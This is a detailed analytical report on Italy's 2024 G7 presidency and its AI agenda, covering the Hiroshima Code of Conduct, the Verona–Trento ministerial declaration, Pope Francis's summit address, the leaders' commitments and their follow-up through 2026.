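# Italy's 2024 G7 presidency and artificial intelligence

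## What Italy inherited from Japan and set out to do, 2023 to March 2024

Italy chaired the Group of Seven (G7) throughout 2024 and made artificial intelligence one of its themes. The G7 is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders first met in 1975 to discuss economic policy after the oil crisis, and have since added security, climate, health and technology to the agenda.

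The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). Continuity depends on the presidency, which passes to another member each January. The country in the chair acts as a temporary secretariat, hosts the meetings and has the largest say over the agenda, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Media Handbook* (2024). It also decides which outsiders to invite, but it cannot impose an outcome, because a G7 text needs the agreement of the other members. These texts are promises between governments that no court can enforce. The German Federal Ministry of Health, in *The Group of Seven*, credits their influence to the members' combined political and economic weight.

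### The Hiroshima AI Process and its Code of Conduct

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and much of Italy's work on AI continued what Japan had begun. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content). The leaders wanted its discussions finished by the end of the year and suggested topics such as governance, copyright and transparency.

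It moved quickly for diplomacy. The digital ministers adopted a first statement on 7 September, at a video conference that lasted one hour by the schedule in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). On 30 October the leaders welcomed two finished documents in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). One was a set of guiding principles for developers of advanced AI. The other was the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which takes the same 11 headings and fills in what a developer should do under each. In plain words, the 11 actions are:

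1. Test systems for risks before and after release, using outside testers as well as staff, and fix what the tests turn up.
2. Keep watching for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once a system is in use, for instance by rewarding outsiders who report flaws.
3. Publish what each significant new system can do, where it fails, and which uses suit it.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
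5. Write, follow and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Guard against intruders and disloyal insiders, above all to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, with which a thief could run a copy).
7. Where the technology allows, add watermarks or similar signals so that users can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks, and invest in ways to reduce them.
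9. Give priority to AI that helps with large problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to write international technical standards, and adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action is the most specific, and it is fairly concrete for a text that seven governments and the EU agreed within months. Developers should check whether a system could make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself or train other models. The action also covers discrimination, disinformation, threats to privacy and the risk of a chain reaction that harms an entire city.

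The Code of Conduct is also voluntary. In October 2023, companies could endorse it without having to report to anyone or accept inspections, and they faced no penalty for ignoring any of its actions. The governments promised only to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools, and encouraged developers to assess themselves in the meantime. They described the Code as guidance for organisations while governments worked on more lasting rules, and said each jurisdiction could implement the actions in its own way.

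On 1 December 2023 the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) combined the year's work into a Comprehensive Policy Framework with four parts: the principles, the Code of Conduct, a report on generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and joint projects. The ministers also extended the principles from developers to everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the framework the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders have agreed, and a promising sign of international alignment.

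The December statement came with a work plan for Italy's year. The G7 members were to win support from more governments, press developers to commit to the Code while preparing a proposal on monitoring, and continue joint projects against disinformation and other problems of generative AI. Italy therefore began its presidency with part of its AI agenda already set, and monitoring was the hardest item on it.

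### Who ran what in Italy, and why AI

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni chaired the leaders' summit at Borgo Egnazia in Apulia in June. Two politicians divided the technology work. Alessio Butti, a senator and the undersecretary for technological innovation in Meloni's office, ran the digital track. He chaired the ministers' meeting in Trento on 15 March 2024. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation announced in *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting in Cernobbio* (2024) that he would chair the ministers again in October at Cernobbio, on Lake Como, to complete the Trento commitments. Adolfo Urso, Minister of Enterprises and Made in Italy, ran the industry track, which met in Verona on 14 March and later in Rome.

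The Italian G7 presidency brought industry and digital ministers together because, it argued, new technology was spreading through production so fast that industry ministers had to join a discussion digital ministers had been having by themselves. In practice, Urso's side dealt with AI as a source of productivity, while Butti was responsible for AI in public administration and the Hiroshima AI Process.

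Meloni gave her own reasons two days before the ministers met, in a video message to a conference that Butti's department had organised with Italy's digital agency. In the Italian Government's *President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'* (2024), she called AI the greatest revolution of our time. She argued that earlier machines replaced physical work and left people free for conceptual and organisational tasks. With AI, she said, "human intellect now risks being supplanted", and intellect had always kept machines from replacing people. She therefore concluded that AI could reach its full potential only within ethical rules centred on people and their rights. She said this idea guided her government's work, "starting of course with our Presidency of the G7".

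In the same message she also turned to industrial policy. She spoke of an "Italian way" to develop and govern AI, announced €1 billion of investment through the venture capital arm of the state-backed lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, and promised a national law to supplement the EU's. Her worry was about work and human dignity. She did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or self-copying models, the dangers at the top of the testing list in the Code of Conduct she had inherited from Japan.

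Meloni called AI "a key focus" of the presidency, but in its handbook for journalists, the G7 Italian Presidency listed it after Ukraine, the Middle East, Africa, the Indo-Pacific, migration, energy and food security, and added that the programme also had room for AI. The aim stated there was to keep AI under human control and to put into practice *algoretica*, or algor-ethics, Pope Francis's word for building ethical principles into algorithms.

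### The Verona and Trento declaration

The two March meetings produced a single text, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), with 62 numbered paragraphs and four annexes. Much of it concerns semiconductors, quantum technology, satellites and undersea cables. The ministers endorsed an Italian proposal for a report on what helps and hinders companies, especially small ones, in adopting AI. The report was due by the end of the year and was to collect national policies and case studies and make recommendations. The ministers also took note of Italy's idea for an AI Hub for Sustainable Development, aimed mainly at Africa. Italy was still "gathering ideas" for the hub.

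The G7 Italian Presidency scheduled a short day in Trento, with one hour for AI in public administration and digital government, 55 minutes for the Hiroshima AI Process, and 20 minutes for closing remarks and adoption of the declaration. Such a schedule works only if officials have agreed on nearly all of the declaration's wording beforehand.

Italy added the subject of AI in the public sector. It suited Butti, whose department works on the Italian state's digital services. It was probably also easy to agree on, because governments can discuss how their own offices use AI without conceding anything about how they regulate companies.

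The main product was to be a toolkit, which the ministers described in Annex 2 and wanted finished within the Italian presidency. They started from common problems in public administration, such as tight budgets, poor access to good data, untrained staff, and AI systems whose workings officials cannot explain. They wrote that these problems matter most where a government decision may affect someone's rights or safety. The toolkit was to help officials judge whether AI is worth using for a given task, identify the skills and job profiles they would need, and survey the policies required to guide its use. It would include real cases and draw on existing work by the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. Butti presented the finished version at Cernobbio in October, according to *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting's Joint Statement* from Italy's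 Department for Digital Transformation. A companion project, in Annex 4, was a compendium of digital public services in G7 countries, with a comparison of their approaches to digital identity.

Annex 3 covers the Hiroshima AI Process, and its three actions closely follow the December 2023 work plan. G7 ministers agreed to spread the principles and the Code of Conduct to more countries and organisations, to continue joint projects on disinformation and transparency, and to "identify, develop, and introduce appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring" how organisations that commit to the Code apply it.

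In March 2024 the governments undertook to introduce monitoring, having undertaken in October and December 2023 only to develop proposals for it. Besides making developers more accountable, monitoring was now also meant to help governments understand the "impact and effectiveness" of the Code. That goal is more demanding because it requires finding out whether the Code changes how companies behave. The governments set no deadline for monitoring, though both the toolkit and the report on small firms had one.

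They also left open whether monitoring meant that developers would report on themselves or that outsiders would check their conduct. Official summaries differed slightly. *The G7 Ministerial meeting on Tech and Digital will take place* (2024), published by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation two days before Trento, referred to "voluntary monitoring of the adoption" of the Code. The department's *G7* (2024), published on the day itself, referred to "monitoring the voluntary adoption", which made only the adoption plainly optional. The summary in the UK Government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024) was more cautious, saying that members would "explore the development of mechanisms". The framework that followed in February 2025 was for companies to report on themselves.

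Some of the companies concerned were in Trento that day, where the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a Rome think tank, held a side event for Japan, Italy and Canada, the past, current and next holders of the presidency. According to the IAI's *Innovazione digitale e governance dell'intelligenza artificiale*, participants discussed how to get more organisations to join the Hiroshima AI Process and how to begin voluntary monitoring. They issued their own statement, the *Trento AI Declaration*, which lists 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI. The signatories stressed the importance of continued work on "an implementation framework" for the Code. The declaration is evidence of industry goodwill towards the project, but signing it was easy because nobody had yet proposed what the companies would have to disclose.

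In paragraph 15 of the declaration, the ministers called for interoperability between national AI rules, meaning that different rules should fit together well enough for a company to work under several of them. They also recognised that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". All of them could therefore sign, although the EU was pursuing a binding law, the AI Act, and the United States and Britain preferred lighter regulation. In news from Verona the day before, Fonte and Jones of Reuters had reported the Italian presidency as saying that ministers had agreed to align their rules on AI, but the declaration contains no such agreement.

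The Italian business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* described the declaration as a box full of principles and commitments, some of them "more generic than the initial ambitions". The article survives as an unsigned repost on the site of SIVeMP Veneto, a regional union of public-sector vets, and can be dated to 16 March because it refers to the Trento session as "yesterday". The newspaper attributed the "may vary" passage to the divide between Europe, which had just approved the AI Act, and the Americans and British. The divide was real, but the G7 ministers had already used almost the same sentence in December, so Italy inherited this compromise too.

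The newspaper's clearest example of a reduced ambition was the space economy, which Italy had promoted but several countries preferred to discuss elsewhere. On AI, the record is mixed. On 13 March, Italy's Department for Digital Transformation had proposed a toolkit for the "ethical and human-centered" use of AI in the public sector. The G7 ministers adopted a description without either adjective, in which the toolkit serves "an open and enabling environment" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Their declaration does not mention algor-ethics and devotes one sentence to ethics, in paragraph 8. On monitoring, however, Italy obtained a stronger commitment than the one it had inherited.

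## Pope Francis's address to the summit, 14 June 2024

The ministers' March declaration contained only one sentence on ethics. Meloni gave the subject much more prominence at the leaders' summit by inviting Pope Francis to speak. She announced his visit on the Italian Government's website on 26 April 2024, noting that no pope had taken part in a G7 meeting before. She called AI "the greatest anthropological challenge of our time" and said that Italy wanted rules to keep it centred on people and under human control.

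Meloni's main argument for inviting the Pope was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles backed by the Holy See. Its signatories promise AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, coordinates the project, and leaders of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco have signed it, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will join G7 discussion on AI*. Meloni described the Rome Call as a way to put algor-ethics, or ethics for algorithms, into practice, and said Italy would bring it to the other leaders' attention. She said openly that the visit would bring prestige to Italy and the G7. She also predicted that the Pope would make "a decisive contribution" to a regulatory, ethical and cultural framework for AI.

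### The session at Borgo Egnazia

Francis spoke on the afternoon of 14 June in the outreach session, which was open to invited guests and covered AI, energy, Africa and the Mediterranean. The G7's summary (2024) lists the leaders of four African countries (Kenya, Algeria, Tunisia and Mauritania) and of India, Brazil, Argentina, Türkiye, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, along with the heads of the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the African Development Bank.

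*President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'* (2024) put AI first among the session's challenges. Meloni introduced two keynote speakers: Francis on AI, and President Mohamed Ould Ghazouani of Mauritania, then chair of the African Union, on what Africa expected. She also rejected the idea of "the West against the rest". The wide guest list therefore had a diplomatic purpose largely unrelated to AI.

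Francis told the leaders that he had a long and a short version of his address and would read only the short one, according to the transcript in the Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He did so because of the time limit for speakers, but the full text still entered the official record, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). Press reports quoted both versions, so the difference is easy to miss. Catholic News Service, for example, opened its story with a line that Francis did not read out, about making AI a "bulwark" against technocracy.

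When he had finished, Meloni thanked him for words that were an inspiration "for each of us" and for agreeing to stay and listen to the others. She then asked the press to leave, according to ANSA's *Meloni al Papa, le sue parole sono d'ispirazione per tutti* (2024), and the leaders held their discussion in private.

### From tools to decisions

The full English text is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Francis began by saying that AI is "above all else a tool", and that whether it does good or harm depends on how people use it. He gave the example of flint knives, which our ancestors used both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other.

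He then qualified the comparison, saying that a knife stays under its holder's control, while AI can adapt by itself to a task and, if its designers allow it, make choices independently of any person. He also predicted that neither users nor programmers would fully control whether advanced AI does good, especially once AI programs communicate directly with one another to improve their performance. This is the closest he came to discussing the dangers on the Code of Conduct's testing list, such as systems that copy themselves. He left the passage out of the short version.

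In both versions, most of Francis's argument depends on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical *choice* among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts" they can *decide*. In the written text, Francis described a decision as a more strategic element of a choice, one that demands practical evaluation. He linked it to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' term for the practical wisdom to judge what to do in a particular case. He argued that decisions must therefore stay with people, and that humanity would face "a future without hope" if people had to depend on the choices of machines.

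Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding is weaker than it looks as an account of what machines can do. If a decision is a more strategic kind of choice, the difference is one of degree, and an AI system that sets intermediate goals and weighs one aim against another is already partly deciding. Functionalists, the philosophers who define mental states by what they do and not by what they are made of, would see no barrier to a machine deciding fully. Francis needs a difference in kind, but the only support he offered for one was the phrase "in their hearts", which suggests that deciding requires an inner life and a conscience. That may be right, but he gave no argument for it.

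His practical conclusion does not depend on it, though. Even if a machine could judge as wisely as a person, people would still have a claim to run their own lives, and somebody would still have to answer for a prison sentence or an air strike. On this reading, the argument is about responsibility, and progress in AI does not weaken it. Francis did not discuss the harm that could come from keeping decisions with people. If machines made fewer mistakes than doctors in some kind of diagnosis, leaving the decision to doctors would harm some patients, and a government would have to decide how much harm to accept for the sake of human responsibility.

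### War and prisons

Francis then applied the distinction to war. He asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, and ultimately to ban their use. He wanted them to start with a concrete commitment to more human control. He asked for *significativo controllo umano* in the Italian original, which is close to "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in arms-control debates. The Vatican's English translation uses the vaguer "proper human control".

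He added that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being". The verb is "choose" in Italian too, so he ruled out even the kind of technical choice that he accepts from machines elsewhere.

In the written text, Francis discussed software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts whether the person will reoffend, using the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessments, and it may also use ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objected that prejudices in the categories of data can carry over into the prediction, so that ethnicity or an old unpaid parking fine counts against someone. He also said that a machine cannot take into account that people change and can surprise us.

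Francis's objection about prejudice is stronger than his objection about change. A program can take account of change if someone gives it newer information, and a human judge who assesses risk also reasons from past cases. His warning that such software may in practice decide a person's future is also more convincing, because a judge who approves whatever the program recommends has only formal control.

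### Numbers, repetition and neutrality

Francis also wrote that an algorithm is "neither objective nor neutral". In the Italian text, he reasoned that algorithms rest on algebra and so can examine only what people have expressed in numbers. This shows that algorithms are limited in scope, not that they are biased. A thermometer, for example, gives only numbers but measures temperature objectively.

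He made a better argument in a passage that he did read out, and he repeated its main line, "no innovation is neutral", for emphasis. He said that technology serves a purpose and arranges power by enabling some people to act and preventing others, so it always reflects something of its makers' view of the world. The prison software is a good example, because somebody chose which facts about a prisoner should count. But the passage is hard to reconcile with his starting point, because if a tool already favours some people over others, whether it does good or harm cannot depend only on how it is used.

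His description of generative AI has held up least well. He wrote that it is not really "generative", because it searches large stores of data for information and repackages it in the style requested. He said it develops no new analyses or concepts and treats ideas as more valid the more often it finds them repeated. This was already imprecise in 2024, because a language model without a search tool composes text from patterns learned in training rather than looking up passages.

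Mathematical results from 2026 have since refuted the broader claim. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a method whose core an internal Claude model found with no human input. The method disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a basic logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers had relied on the conjecture in many other results, so a system that merely reinforced common opinion would have repeated it.

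Francis feared that students who rely on AI tools would repeat notions instead of thinking for themselves, which can happen however original the tools' output is.

### Algor-ethics and the appeal to politics

Francis's response was partly ethical. He told the leaders that people rank values differently and might never agree on a single ranking, but could still find shared principles for resolving dilemmas. He gave the Rome Call and its support for algor-ethics as an example. In the written text, he described the principles as a platform that cultures, religions, international organisations and large companies could all support.

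This approach is attractive because most governments and companies can support both transparency and security. Its weakness is that their support does not settle which should take priority when the two conflict, for instance when publishing details of a system would help attackers. Francis had just said that the world lacks agreement on how to rank such principles.

He also warned that AI might narrow our view of the world to what numbers and ready-made categories can express, and so strengthen the "technocratic paradigm", his term in the 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'* for treating nature and people as material for technical control. He argued that only politics could resist this, and he defended politics against its poor reputation. Departing from his text, he quoted an earlier pope's view that politics is the highest form of charity. He also recommended *The Lord of the World*, an early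 twentieth-century English novel about a future without politics in which everything becomes uniform.

He ended by saying that everyone must use AI well and that politics must create the conditions for this. Apart from the weapons ban, he proposed no specific law, treaty or institution.

### Reactions, and the Holy See since

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Catholics. Stefano Fontana (2024), in *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa* ("a lost opportunity"), found the speech too technical and its ethics without foundation. He wrote that Francis had asked the leaders to look for agreement on some principles, which was good for a politician's speech but too little for a pope's. Catholic teaching bases human dignity on God and on a natural moral law that all people can know by reason. Without these, Fontana argued, agreement is only a convergence of opinions or interests. He contrasted the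 speech with the 2009 encyclical *Caritas in veritate*, in which Benedict XVI had appealed to both God and natural law.

Fontana was wrong to say that Francis never mentioned God. Both versions of the address open with a verse of scripture and describe AI as a product of the creative potential that God gave human beings. Fontana's complaint about foundations is stronger, since Francis asserted human dignity and left the explanation to a footnote citing *Dignitas Infinita*, a Vatican declaration of April 2024. But Francis was speaking to Hindu, Muslim and secular leaders as well as Christian ones, and an argument from Catholic natural law would have given many of them little reason to agree.

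*PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary in Il Sussidiario, objected to the subject of the address. It argued that asking the Pope about AI while two wars were under way was prophetic but also limiting, and that he was no expert on AI and others had clearly written much of his text. From a secular angle, Davies (2024), in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, took the invitation itself as a sign of how important AI had become to the summit.

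The Holy See has continued to address AI since the summit. In January 2025, under Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note arguing that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. He called for robust regulation and urged developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). On war, he wrote that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable", as quoted in Truthout's *Pope Leo Issues Encyclical Warning of AI's Potential Dangers If Left Unregulated* (2026).

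### What the leaders adopted the same day

The leaders released their communiqué on 14 June, the day Francis spoke, but did not grant his request on weapons. They recognised a need for a framework for "responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse two existing texts on responsible use. A government can support such a framework and endorse both texts while still building autonomous weapons, provided it considers its use of them responsible and lawful.

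The G7 leaders came much closer to Francis's position on courts. They wrote that AI systems "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges" or with judicial independence. This nearly turns his distinction between choice and decision into policy, and it addresses the danger in his prison example. Their section on AI, however, did not mention algor-ethics or the Rome Call, or use the word "ethics". Most of their AI commitments concerned company reporting, jobs and development.

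The speech is unlikely to have produced either passage. G7 justice ministers had adopted almost the same sentence about judges five weeks earlier, in the G7's *Venice Declaration* (2024) of 10 May, and Francis did not read his prison example aloud. The passage on military AI was also being drafted before he arrived. On 2 June the Japanese agency Kyodo reported that the draft would call for a responsible framework, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media "This Year G7 Joint Statement to Coordinate Explicit Responsibility"*.

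By 13 June the leaders' negotiators, known as sherpas, had finalised a draft that the leaders had yet to examine, according to ANSA's *Word abortion not in final G7 draft statement* (2024). But diplomats told the news agency Askanews that day that talks were still open (*Le polemiche sul mancato riferimento all'aborto nelle conclusioni G7*, 2024). Late changes were therefore possible, but the dispute was about abortion, and there is no sign that anyone reopened the passages on AI.

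Abortion is also the only subject on which an Italian minister linked the wording to the Pope. Francesco Lollobrigida, the agriculture minister and Meloni's brother-in-law, suggested that the Pope's presence explained why Meloni felt so strongly about it, according to CNN (2024). ANSA quoted him as saying, more cautiously, that he did not know whether a reference to abortion would have been appropriate at a summit the Pope was attending. Italian sources told ANSA that the existing terms already implied abortion.

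Francis could have influenced the drafting before he spoke. Much of the address repeats his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, so his views were already public. Italian officials also had seven weeks between the announcement and the summit. But the weapons passage falls well short of his position, and the justice ministers had their own reasons to protect judges.

In their summary of the outreach session, the leaders wrote that Francis's intervention "enriched and steered the discussion". The discussion was private, so outsiders cannot check this. The leaders recorded points about productivity, disruption to jobs, workers' rights, skills, digital divides and Italy's proposed AI Hub. Their call for "human-centric, ethic AI" came nearest to his theme, but they recorded nothing about weapons or about leaving decisions to people. Meloni had promised in April that his contribution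 would be "decisive". In the communiqué, the leaders thanked him for his presence and "his contribution" without using that word.

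## What the leaders promised on AI in June 2024, and what followed

The sentences on judges and military AI were a small part of what the leaders adopted at Borgo Egnazia. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counted 25 commitments on AI among the summit's 465, up from six at Hiroshima the year before. Kirton is a member of the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that records the commitments leaders make at summits and checks whether governments act on them.

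The number of commitments partly depends on how the group divides up sentences. It counted three in a single 2018 line about involving women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people in AI. The leaders' choice of verb is a better guide to how strong a commitment is. In the AI section of the G7 communiqué, the verbs range from a request to named ministers down to a simple welcome.

| Strength | Subject | What the leaders wrote |
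|---|---|---|
| Task for named ministers | AI at work | They asked labour ministers to develop an action plan |
| Promise to act themselves | Compatible rules | They would "step up" efforts to make their approaches fit together, and consult more |
| Promise to act themselves | National AI institutes | They committed to deeper coordination |
| Promise to act themselves | Small firms | They committed to more cooperation on adopting AI |
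| "Will work towards" | Brand | They would try to develop a label for organisations in the reporting framework |
| "Look forward to" | Reporting framework | They expected a pilot before the ministers met in October |
| "Encourage" | Competition | They wanted competition authorities to watch the AI industry and prevent harm early |
| "Encourage" | Military AI | They wanted more states to endorse two texts on responsible use |
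| "Welcome" | AI Hub, public-sector toolkit, Venice Justice Group | They approved of work by Italy or by their ministers |

The leaders welcomed two AI projects that required little of them because others would do the work. One was "the Italian Presidency's decision" to set up the AI Hub, which committed Italy but not the other members. The other was the toolkit, and Butti presented the finished version four months later. The Venice Justice Group was a new forum for justice authorities to coordinate on global problems, including AI, but the leaders gave it no specific AI task.

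The promise on compatible rules would be easy to keep, although it sounds firmer. The leaders repeated the ministers' caveat that approaches "may vary across G7 members", and a government could comply by attending meetings and describing its own laws. In the summary at the front of the communiqué, the leaders promised to "develop" the brand, but in the AI section they promised only to work towards it.

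The leaders could do little more than encourage the competition authorities, many of which decide for themselves what to investigate. The authorities met to discuss AI in October 2024. In 2026, the G7's digital ministers welcomed plans for a summit on competition in computing power, data, energy and talent.

The AI section contains no binding rule for developers and no plan to write one together. The leaders also did not set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a system back. They named risks concerning human rights, jobs, competition, warfare and the courts, but did not repeat the Code of Conduct's warnings about systems that copy themselves or help build biological weapons.

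The leaders also named no sum for AI safety or anything else in the section, although elsewhere in the communiqué they promised Ukraine about $50 billion. The members' split over regulation explains the lack of binding rules, but the lack of money is harder to excuse, because governments that disagree about regulation can still each pay for safety research.

### The labour ministers' action plan

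The labour ministers finished their task in three months. They met in Cagliari, Sardinia, on 12 and 13 September 2024 with the head of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and representatives of unions and employers (G7, *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges*, 2024). Their plan for using AI at work covers training, automation, health and safety, and dialogue between employers and workers (Piel, *G7 labour ministers agree action plan for trusted, human-centred AI*, 2024).

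Trade unions gave the G7 labour ministers' AI plan a mixed reception. TUAC, the unions' advisory committee at the OECD, praised its commitment to involving and consulting workers but complained that the ministers had ignored the cost-of-living and climate crises (*Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*). The Civil 7 (C7), a forum of non-governmental organisations that lobbies the G7, wanted stronger legislation. Its *G7 Labour and Employment* urged countries to act so that the plan would not remain "an appreciable declaration of intent".

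The main follow-up came in December 2025, when the G7 labour ministers launched a collection of best practices, with contributions from member governments, the OECD and the ILO (G7, 2025). Governments and employers are not required to follow the examples.

The G7's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use* bases its case for AI at work partly on OECD surveys in which about 80% of workers who use AI reported better performance and only 8% reported negative effects. The surveys recorded workers' own impressions and left out anyone who lost a job to AI. OECD researchers published the results in 2023, so they provide little evidence about the systems people work with now.

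In 2026, under France's presidency, the G7's employment officials created an online AI Training Hub, and the digital ministers planned to add a tool for small firms to assess their readiness for AI. These measures are useful to firms that want help, but they do not give workers the stronger legal protection that the Civil 7 had asked for.

### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

In March 2024 Italy was still gathering ideas for the hub. By June it had the UN Development Programme (UNDP) as a partner and planned for the hub to support local AI industries in developing countries through partnerships with governments and companies. The hub opened in Rome in June 2025. Urso's industry ministry runs it with UNDP as part of the Mattei Plan, Meloni's programme for cooperation with Africa.

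On the day of the launch, Meloni and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced two agreements to support it, one with the Commission and the other between Urso's ministry and Microsoft. UNDP wrote that they committed "significant resources".

According to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi, the hub has mobilised 1.5 million hours of computing time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Much of the equipment is in Bologna, where the Italian consortium CINECA operates the Leonardo supercomputer.

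The first group of users consists of 130 African startups, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). If they shared the 1.5 million hours equally, each would get about 11,500, the equivalent of running 16 chips non-stop for a month. That is far too little to train a leading model, but it is enough to adapt an existing one to a new language or a medical task, and could significantly help a small company that cannot afford such chips.

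One of the users, Crane AI Labs, has processed Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda, on Leonardo. According to UNDP, it was the first language technology company from Africa to use a European supercomputer in this way. Another company in the hub's network, Chestify AI Labs, has screened nearly 50,000 patients with software that helps read chest X-rays. It is unclear how much of that screening depended on the hub.

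At a meeting in Bologna in June 2026, African companies and their partners signed seven agreements. DeepLeaf, which detects crop diseases, will have an Italian agricultural research institute check its models. Other plans are less firm. The Italian company Twist "expressed interest" in supplying refurbished phones and laptops for voice AI that works offline.

UNDP helps run the hub, so it has an interest in presenting it favourably, and it mostly counts startups, agreements and access to computers. Later studies will have to examine whether farmers lose fewer crops or patients get better diagnoses. Even so, the hub has given named companies something they can use, which is more than most of the communiqué's other AI promises have produced.

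### AI institutes under new names

Some G7 governments had set up public institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks. The leaders promised closer coordination between these institutes to work towards a "shared understanding of risk management" and advance international standards.

An International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. The Apulia summit probably did little to bring it about, because governments had already agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May to link their institutes. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy, where the leaders made the promise, has no seat of its own and takes part only through the EU, as does Germany.

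The British and American AI safety institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned overview, says CAISI also moved from safety evaluation towards promoting innovation. Both bodies now put more emphasis on national security.

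In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Despite all this, the network still has the same ten members, including the United States, and they have produced a joint document on best practice, according to Britain's AISI (2026). They work together on how to measure what a model can do. Agreement on this is useful because governments can hardly compare risks if they test for them differently. But agreement on measurement does not settle which test result should stop a release, and the network has no power to stop one.

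Progress on the leaders' larger aim has been slow. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) wrote that they would "initiate discussions" with members of the network and the OECD on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. The leaders had taken up much the same subject in Apulia nearly two years earlier.

### What a compliance score of 94% means

The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed whether governments kept 20 of the summit's commitments over the 11 months to 15 May 2025. One was specifically about AI, a promise to work to ensure that it "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work".

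Each member could score +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU all scored +1, and France scored 0. The average was +0.88, which the group converts to 94% on a scale where −1 is 0%, 0 is 50% and +1 is 100%.

A member got full marks for at least four "strong" actions, at home or abroad, such as retraining programmes, research funding and work with companies to develop opportunities in AI. It got 0 for one to three strong actions, or for at least four weak ones such as attending meetings. A member that promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusion was supposed to get −1.

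Rudolph and MacKellar counted a wide range of actions, as Canada's entry shows. They listed C$79.1 million for a telecoms project with Ericsson, Canada's admission to an EU research programme, the launch of its AI safety institute, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's attendance at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The institute's money came from a budget that the Canadian government had presented in April 2024, two months before the G7 summit. France, which hosted the Paris summit, was the only member to score 0.

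The 94% is therefore evidence that governments were working on AI. To show that the summit had an effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison, for instance with the same governments a year earlier or with similar countries outside the G7. Under their rule, a government could score +1 even if its officials had never read the communiqué. Most rich countries with an active AI policy would probably take four strong actions in 11 months.

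G7 members averaged 92% on AI in the group's earlier scores, against 78% for all subjects. Kirton draws the much stronger conclusion that governments do what their leaders promised. The AI average covers only four commitments, one each from the 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 summits. It too measures activity after a promise, without showing that the promise caused it.

Rudolph and MacKellar's 20 commitments include neither the reporting framework nor the brand, so the 94% figure does not cover the project that connected Italy's presidency most directly to the companies building advanced AI.

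### Canada in 2025 and France in 2026

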